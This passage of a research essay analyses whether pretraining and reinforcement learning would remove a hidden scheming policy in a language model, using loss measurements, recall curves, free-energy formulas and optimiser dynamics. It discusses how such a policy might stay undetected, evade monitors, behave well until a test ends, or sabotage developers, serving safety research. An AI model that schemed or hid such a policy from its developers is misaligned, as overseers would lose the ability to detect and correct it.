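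This assumes that the developer knows which facts to ask about. If only 5% of the test's answers are affected, the average gap falls to 0.05 nats and the number of tokens needed rises to 32,400. That is still far fewer than a general test needs, but it takes work to write thousands of questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, and facts too obscure for the model to have learned are no use.

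Lu and Zhang recommend publishing a recall curve alongside the loss. The curve addresses this problem by covering a range of frequencies. To produce it, the developer adds invented facts to the training text at known frequencies and later tests how often the model recalls each group. Their 72 million tokens of biographies would make up less than 0.001% of a 10-trillion-token training run. A large run would probably need more exposures per fact, but even 100 times as much material would be less than 0.1% of the text.

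A recall curve works well for detecting an effect as large as that of 4-bit training, but a second policy could have a much smaller one. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model stored a fact was proportional to the model's capacity to the power −1.15. Losing 1% of capacity would therefore multiply this threshold by 0.99^−1.15, or about 1.012. Lu and Zhang trained six pairs of models, and their interval for the multiplier on biographies alone still ran from 1.16 to 1.50. If the variation between seeds stayed the same, it would take more than 400 pairs to get a 95% interval narrow enough to distinguish 1.012 from 1.

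The aimed test is sensitive because it covers only the few facts that the policy displaced. A recall curve averages those facts with many that both models know and many that neither knows. The curve could reveal a policy that used a quarter of a model's capacity, for which the same formula gives a multiplier of 1.39, but a policy that large would be noticeable in other ways.

Factual recall can also be used to estimate a model's size, and an estimate well below the true size might suggest that something else was using the space. Li's test is far too coarse to detect a loss of 1%. Accuracy rises by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a model with 1% fewer parameters should score 0.07 points lower, which is about one more wrong answer in 1,311 questions. A model exactly typical for its size would have to lose roughly two thirds of its effective capacity before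 its estimate fell outside the 90% prediction interval. Refusals could also lower the score far more than a 1% displacement would.

Comparing two versions of one model would be more precise than comparing one model with 93 others. If a developer measured the probability of each answer before and after reinforcement learning, refusals and differences between model families would matter less. The comparison would still include every change from the extra training, including any facts overwritten for reasons unrelated to scheming.

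### Loss as a safety yardstick

OpenAI and Anthropic have argued about how much a model's loss reveals. In the November 2026 post that gave OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based partly on perplexity. Developers would not train models beyond a limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

Pachocki argues that reductions in loss have come with new abilities that nobody predicted. GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's code was about 0.91 nats, and the company's models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76. An increase of 0.001 nats would be less than 1% of that 0.15-nat difference and would not show in figures rounded to two decimal places.

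Pachocki also expects that, as models approach the irreducible loss, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence. If so, a tiny increase in loss could hide a substantial decline in ability, much as Gwern's argument implies.

Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and objecting to basing a limit on loss. His objections include examples from OpenAI's own models, and the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家 gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

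| Model | Pretraining loss (nats) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but reinforcement learning made o1 and o3 much more capable. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores below both. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same pattern in Anthropic's models, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

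The recorded pretraining loss would not help detect a second policy, such as a disposition to scheme, that developed during reinforcement learning. It was measured before that training, so it would stay the same however much knowledge the model then lost. The developer would have to measure the loss on ordinary text again afterward, and the new figure would include all the other effects of reinforcement learning.

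Changes in how a company measures loss could also hide a small rise in loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, notes a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for the new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into 1% fewer tokens and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises by about 1%. At 0.8 nats, that is 0.008 nats, with no change in the model's knowledge. Measuring loss per byte would avoid this problem, but the measured loss could still shift if developers changed the test text or the mix of training data.

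According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability index measured after all training with direct tests of whether a model can evade its safety monitors, and would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also wants outside auditors working within the companies to check the results. A direct test of evasion measures the dangerous behaviour itself, so its result doesn't depend on how much the behaviour raises the model's loss. But a model that recognised the test could behave well until it was over.

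### What missing facts would reveal

If a developer found that a model recalled fewer obscure facts than expected, there could be several innocent explanations. Lu and Zhang's experiments show that rounding errors in the gradients can cause such a deficit in a model with no second policy. A different mix of training text could also cause it by showing the model those facts less often, as could fine-tuning that overwrote some of them or training that made the model decline to answer when unsure.

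How much the deficit should increase suspicion depends on how often it would occur anyway:

odds after the test = odds before × P(deficit | policy) / P(deficit | no policy)

If every model with a second policy has such a deficit, and half of the models without a second policy have it for other reasons, then finding the deficit doubles the odds that a model has a second policy. Someone who started from Carlsmith's estimate of 25% would raise it to 40%. The increase would be smaller if only some second policies caused a measurable deficit.

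Further experiments could rule out some explanations for the missing facts. Asking for probabilities instead of answers would help to separate refusals from ignorance. If the model learned the missing facts after more exposures without losing others, it had probably been learning slowly, not running out of capacity. If learning each new fact made the model forget an old one, that would suggest a shortage of capacity. But developers often add code, mathematics and new languages to a model's training, and these also take up capacity. A recall test could give the same score whether the model had used the capacity for Portuguese or for a plan to deceive its developers.

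## How strongly training would push against a second policy

A developer can detect the increase in loss from a second policy only by comparing the model with a baseline, and an increase of 0.001 nats would usually be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs. Gradient descent needs no baseline because it follows the slope of the loss, so it can act on an increase far too small for anyone to notice. However, a developer might also measure a clear increase that gradient descent never corrects, because no small change to the weights would reduce it.

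### Adding up the loss over a whole run

Suppose a second policy raises the loss by one millionth of a nat per token. Over a training run of 10¹³ tokens, this comes to

10⁻⁶ × 10¹³ = 10⁷ nats

The loss is a negative log probability, so a model without the policy would give the whole training text a probability e^(10⁷) times as high as a model with it would. That factor has over four million digits. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and updates it according to how well that setting predicts the data, so it would multiply the odds against the policy by this factor.

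No ordinary prior in favour of scheming could outweigh that. One argument for expecting schemers is that many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while few goals would make it behave well for other reasons. Carlsmith illustrates this with an invented ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals to each alternative. That ratio is only 69 nats, so a loss gap of one millionth of a nat per token would cancel it after 69 million tokens, less than 0.001% of the run. Carlsmith similarly points out that if each step of gradient descent at least halved the range of possible goals, 100 extra steps would be enough to cancel the ratio.

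This sum is the same whether the extra loss falls on common words or on obscure facts. If training compared whole models in this way, confining the extra loss to the tail would not protect a second policy.

### Weighing loss against complexity

A Bayesian learner also takes account of complexity. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe created singular learning theory to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. The theory's central result is the free-energy formula, which *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) sets out in full. Without its smaller terms, it is

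F = nL + λ ln n

where n is the number of training examples, L is a solution's average loss and λ is its learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. The learner gives the most probability to the region of weight settings with the lowest F.

The complexity term comes from counting weight settings. Near a solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε^λ. After n examples, only settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum still fit the data well, so their volume is proportional to n^−λ, and its negative logarithm is λ ln n. A simple solution has a low λ because many settings produce it. In a conventional statistical model, each parameter adds ½ to λ, but neural networks have many redundant parameters that add less. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports that in the Pythia language models, estimates of λ closely track how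 far a model can be compressed.

If we treat each token as one example, ln n is about 30 for a run of 10¹³ tokens. Each unit of λ then adds about 30 nats, while the second policy's extra loss adds 10 million. If a model without the policy filled the free space with facts, the two models might be about equally complex, and training would favor the one with the lower loss. For training to favor the model with the policy, that model's λ would have to be lower by about 334,000, which in a conventional model would mean about 670,000 fewer parameters.

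A schemer might save some parameters by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith assumes, conservatively, that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most one millionth of a trillion-parameter model. Saving a million parameters would lower the free energy by about 15 million nats, more than enough to make up for the extra loss. But a footnote in Carlsmith's summary post, *New report*, gives a much smaller estimate. If the model already has 10¹⁵ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick one out. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most 50 parameters, which would lower the free energy by about 750 nats, far too little to make up for the extra loss.

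The formula is an approximation for large n, and in a model with a trillion parameters, the terms it leaves out could exceed 10 million nats. It is more useful for showing how the balance shifts during training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare a simple, misaligned solution with a complex, aligned one that has a lower loss. The learner favours the simple solution as long as

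n / ln n < Δλ / ΔL

where Δλ and ΔL are the differences in complexity and loss. A developer could therefore write a training objective that only an aligned model satisfies perfectly and still get a misaligned one, because there was too little data to justify the added complexity.

The formula also gives the number of exposures needed for a Bayesian learner to store a single fact. The brass band's founding year takes about three parameters to store, and storing it reduces the loss by 3.91 nats each time it comes up. Three parameters add at most 1.5 to λ, which is a penalty of at most 45 nats, so a Bayesian learner would store the year after about 12 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li's models, which learned by gradient descent, had reached only about half of their full storage capacity after 100 exposures.

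### Is gradient descent Bayesian?

Gradient descent never compares whole models, but it sometimes goes through the same stages as a Bayesian learner. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) found in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* that both kinds of learning moved from simple, high-loss solutions to complex, low-loss ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a similar result from Carroll and colleagues, whose small transformers approached a solution that generalised before settling on a more complex one that memorised.

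*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) cites growing evidence that SGD finds the simpler solutions among those with similar losses. This would work against a second policy that made the model more complex, even if the policy did not increase the loss.

However, agreement about the order of solutions does not mean that the pressure is equally strong. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes that SGD with a fixed learning rate minimises

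F = U − TS

where U is the expected training loss and S is the entropy of the weights, which is higher when they are spread over a larger region. The temperature T sets how much entropy matters, and it rises with the learning rate. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) describes a common version in which T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

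In this picture, a loss gap ΔL at temperature T changes the odds by a factor of e^(ΔL/T). The whole-run calculation corresponds to a temperature of 10⁻¹³. If the real temperature were 10⁻⁶, a gap of one millionth of a nat would change the odds by a factor of only 2.7. Developers usually reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which lowers the temperature, but by then the weights may have little time to move to a different solution.

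*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) models SGD late in training as a particle diffusing through a porous material. It concludes that SGD settles into a modified form of the Bayesian distribution, limited to the regions it can reach. The weights also slow down as training continues. The distance they cover grows with training time t as t^(1/ν), with ν at least 2, so going twice as far takes at least four times as long. A better model without a second policy might therefore exist but be too far away for training to reach. The paper's examples include small networks trained on a toy dataset, so it is uncertain how well these results apply to a large language model.

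### Whether there is a downhill path

Gradient descent would replace a second policy with facts only if it could get there through small changes that each lowered the loss. Such a path exists in Huang and colleagues' toy network, where a more useful feature can gradually replace a less useful one. An idle policy doesn't help lower the training loss, so any fact that does could take its place.

The replacement would start very slowly, though. While the stored direction has turned only slightly towards the new fact, each step multiplies the angle by about 1 + 2ηu, where η is the step size and u is the fact's utility. For the angle to grow a thousandfold takes

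ln 1000 / (2ηu)

steps. With η = 0.01 and u = 10⁻⁶, that is about 350 million. Carlsmith's informal guess is that training a model with over a trillion parameters might take more than a million steps, so the run could end long before the replacement had really begun.

Other optimisers may act faster. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) finds that in a question-answering task, plain SGD learns rare classes poorly, Adam learns them better, and Muon, a newer method that spreads learning more evenly, learns them best. How strongly rare facts push against a second policy therefore depends partly on which optimiser the developer uses.

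The signal is also faint compared with the noise. If the difference in loss between models with and without the policy has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats per token, as assumed in the earlier comparison with a twin, the standard error in a batch of 10 million tokens is about 95 times the gap of one millionth of a nat. Over all 10¹³ tokens, the gap is more than 10 standard errors. The evidence against the policy becomes clear only if its effects on the weights add up over a very large number of batches, and updates from common text can overwrite those effects in the meantime.

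Whether these effects add up depends on where the policy is stored. If it occupied a few neurons that thousands of missing facts could use, many small gradients might push against it at once. If it used small parts of many neurons, the network might have to rearrange other features before it had usable space for any one fact. Rearranging them could make common predictions temporarily worse, so gradient descent would tend to avoid it.

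But an idle policy can disappear even without a competitor. If its weights don't affect training performance, training won't correct them when noise changes them. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, both common choices, a weight with no other updates would lose almost two thirds of its size in about 33,000 steps. This would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, though they did not establish the cause. A policy that shares its weights with useful skills would be better protected, since training would keep restoring those weights.

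### Carlsmith's estimates and the question of slack

Carlsmith's main argument that training might select against schemers is that they have to do extra reasoning. Suppose a network with 1,000 layers can perform fewer than 10,000 sequential steps of computation on each input. If a schemer needs at least ten steps to work out that it should perform well in training, and starts on the task only afterwards, that reasoning uses about 0.1% of the available computation. The schemer's simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith finds it hard to believe that such a small saving would outweigh the extra computation.

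These percentages measure different resources, so they don't show that the disadvantage is a thousand times as large as the advantage. For a rough comparison, we can treat the lost computation as if it were the same fraction of Chinchilla's parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula then implies that the reasoning raises the loss by about 0.00003 nats per token and the simpler goal lowers it by about 0.00000003 nats. Over 10¹³ tokens, even the smaller effect adds up to more than 280,000 nats, so a Bayesian learner would respond to both.

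Carlsmith calls the estimate "very initial and hazy". The penalty would be smaller if the model reasoned about strategy in parallel with its other work or stored its conclusion, and larger if it kept checking for a chance to escape or sabotaged its developers' work. Carlsmith also thinks the penalties and benefits could both be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training or how much space to give the model for written reasoning.

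How much such small differences matter depends on the slack in training, which Carlsmith (2023) discusses in *On “slack” in training*. Training with little slack pushes a model relentlessly towards the highest reward it could achieve, while training with more slack lets models that do somewhat worse survive. Carlsmith tentatively considers pretraining lower in slack than reinforcement learning, and thinks developers might be able to reduce slack by training for longer and on more data.

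Low slack makes training push against a second policy only to the extent that the policy lowers the reward in training. If a model gets the full reward in every training situation and would misbehave only in situations that training never includes, training can't distinguish it from a well-behaved model, however strongly it pushes towards the maximum reward.

In the discussion under *New report*, Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who posts as TurnTrout, objected to this way of reasoning. Turner argues that loss doesn't constrain training tightly enough for us to conclude that SGD will produce an algorithm we've imagined just because we think it would get a lower loss. Developers often stop training early. Also, a small network that learns to copy a larger network's predicted probabilities can reach a substantially lower loss than one that trains on the original data until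 it stops improving. Ordinary training must therefore miss better solutions that the small network could represent.

Turner prefers to describe SGD as making local changes that reduce the loss, and asked what it means in practice to say that training "selects for" low-loss algorithms. Hubinger replied that training does select for low loss, in combination with inductive biases.

Turner's examples are a strong reason to reject the whole-run calculation as a forecast, because they show that training often doesn't produce the best available model. They are weaker evidence about local pressure, since a run can end far above its lowest possible loss and still have removed everything that a steep enough loss gradient pushed against. They also undermine both the claim that training will avoid schemers because they have a higher loss and any claim that it will produce them because they have a lower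 one.

In a reply to a critic, Carlsmith writes that perhaps the strongest single argument against scheming combines two claims. The first is that SGD would favour non-schemers because schemers have to do extra reasoning. The second is that training has so little slack, and depends so little on the order in which a model learns things, that SGD ends up with the model it favours overall. Carlsmith finds both claims plausible but is less confident in them than the critic is.

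### Pretraining: a small cost on every rare fact

In pretraining, every token counts towards the loss. When a document mentions the brass band's founding year, a model that no longer stores the fact has a higher loss, and the gradient pushes it to relearn the fact. A second policy that displaces rare facts therefore raises the loss, however obscure the facts are.

If a second policy increases loss only on rare facts, that still weakens the argument that pretraining would select against a schemer. Gradient descent has more difficulty correcting the same total loss when it is spread across thousands of facts that each appear only a few times. If the policy instead made every common prediction slightly worse, the gradients would recur in every batch and be more likely to point in a consistent direction. The pressure from rare facts might be too slow to remove a policy within one run, but weight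 decay and noise would also weaken a policy that did nothing useful.

Pretraining would also preserve any knowledge of deception that the policy reuses, because that knowledge helps the model predict text. Only the parts of the policy that connect this knowledge to the model's own behaviour would be at risk.

### Reinforcement learning: only the task counts

Reinforcement learning usually scores only whether the model completes its task, so a missing fact doesn't lower the score unless it changes the result. For example, a model can spend this whole stage practising algebra and never be asked about brass bands.

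Direct evidence is lacking on how often obscure facts affect these rewards, but two earlier results suggest that it may not be often. Newer models reason better than older models of the same size but are barely better at recalling obscure facts, so better reasoning does not seem to require knowing more of them. Merullo and colleagues' edited model also lost much less accuracy on trivia when it had a relevant page to read. An agent that can search the web during training could often look up a missing fact, though it would have to know what to search for.

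The ideal learner would also have much less evidence to work with. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free-energy formula to this stage by replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward the model gets:

F = nG + λ ln n

Here G is the regret and n is the number of attempts at tasks. Suppose losing obscure facts lowers the reward by one millionth per attempt. Over 10 million attempts, this adds 10 to the free energy, and a difference of 0.6 in λ would cancel it. In the pretraining case, the difference needed was 334,000. The exact number depends on the scale of the rewards, but the required difference is so much smaller here mainly because there are a million times fewer examples.

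Elliott and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated mouse looking for cheese on a grid of 121 squares. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than anywhere else. The mouse first learned to wander up and left, then to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if possible, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Each time regret fell sharply, estimated complexity rose. An agent could therefore spend a long time on a simple strategy that was clearly not the best.

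In the last stage, the estimated complexity slowly declined although the mouse's behaviour barely changed. This suggests that training can keep simplifying a network after the reward has stopped improving, which might remove machinery that a model doesn't need. But the experiment is very small, and Elliott and colleagues say the exact relationship between their theory and SGD is still an open problem.

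Reinforcement learning can also teach a model only a limited amount. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, so 10 million attempts provide at most 1.25 megabytes. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, a forum post about models such as DeepSeek's R1, uses a different measure and also concludes that reinforcement learning teaches a model only megabytes of information. Most of that information is about which problem-solving strategies work. The post argues that this is reassuring, because the model's reasoning stays close to the mostly benign human text it learned from. But if reinforcement learning changes a model so little, it may also fail to remove a second policy that the model already has.

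The same post predicts that if a model began each solution with a short passage of scheming, reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's would not train the passage away, even with a mild penalty for long answers. The author gives this untested prediction a probability of 75%, arguing that GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, leaves plenty of room for unnecessary behavior and explores alternatives poorly. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer contained the same scheming passage, this comparison would not reinforce dropping it.

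Weight decay would also help less here. With a learning rate of one millionth, which is in the usual range for this stage, and the same decay coefficient as before, 10,000 steps would shrink an unused weight by only 0.1%.

So far the second policy has been idle in training, but a scheming policy may earn reward. If a schemer's long-term aim makes it work harder or guess more accurately what its graders want, the policy has a utility of its own. Its net effect on the reward is

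gain from the policy − loss from what it displaces

and training would reinforce the policy whenever this was positive. A gain of one successful task in 10,000 would be worth 100 times as much as the loss in the example above. Hubinger argues in the *New report* discussion that scheming might even be the easiest way for a model to work out how to do well in training. In that case, the reasoning would not be overhead at all.

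The gain counts only if the model wouldn't get it otherwise. A model that already tries its best at a task has little to gain from a hidden reason to do so. Carlsmith also points out that once a model has stored the conclusion that it should perform well, SGD might keep that useful conclusion and remove the dangerous goal that led to it.

If a second policy displaces only obscure facts, there is therefore little reason to expect the lost knowledge to count against it when it appears or persists during reinforcement learning. Developers could restore some of the pressure by mixing ordinary pretraining text into this stage, so that rare facts counted again. Extra reasoning can lower a model's success on the hard problems that reinforcement learning does score. But a reasoning model may write thousands of words before answering, and a few sentences of strategy would be a small part of that.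 Unless the policy has to check for opportunities constantly, or developers penalise length heavily, the extra reasoning could also have too little effect on reward for training to remove it.
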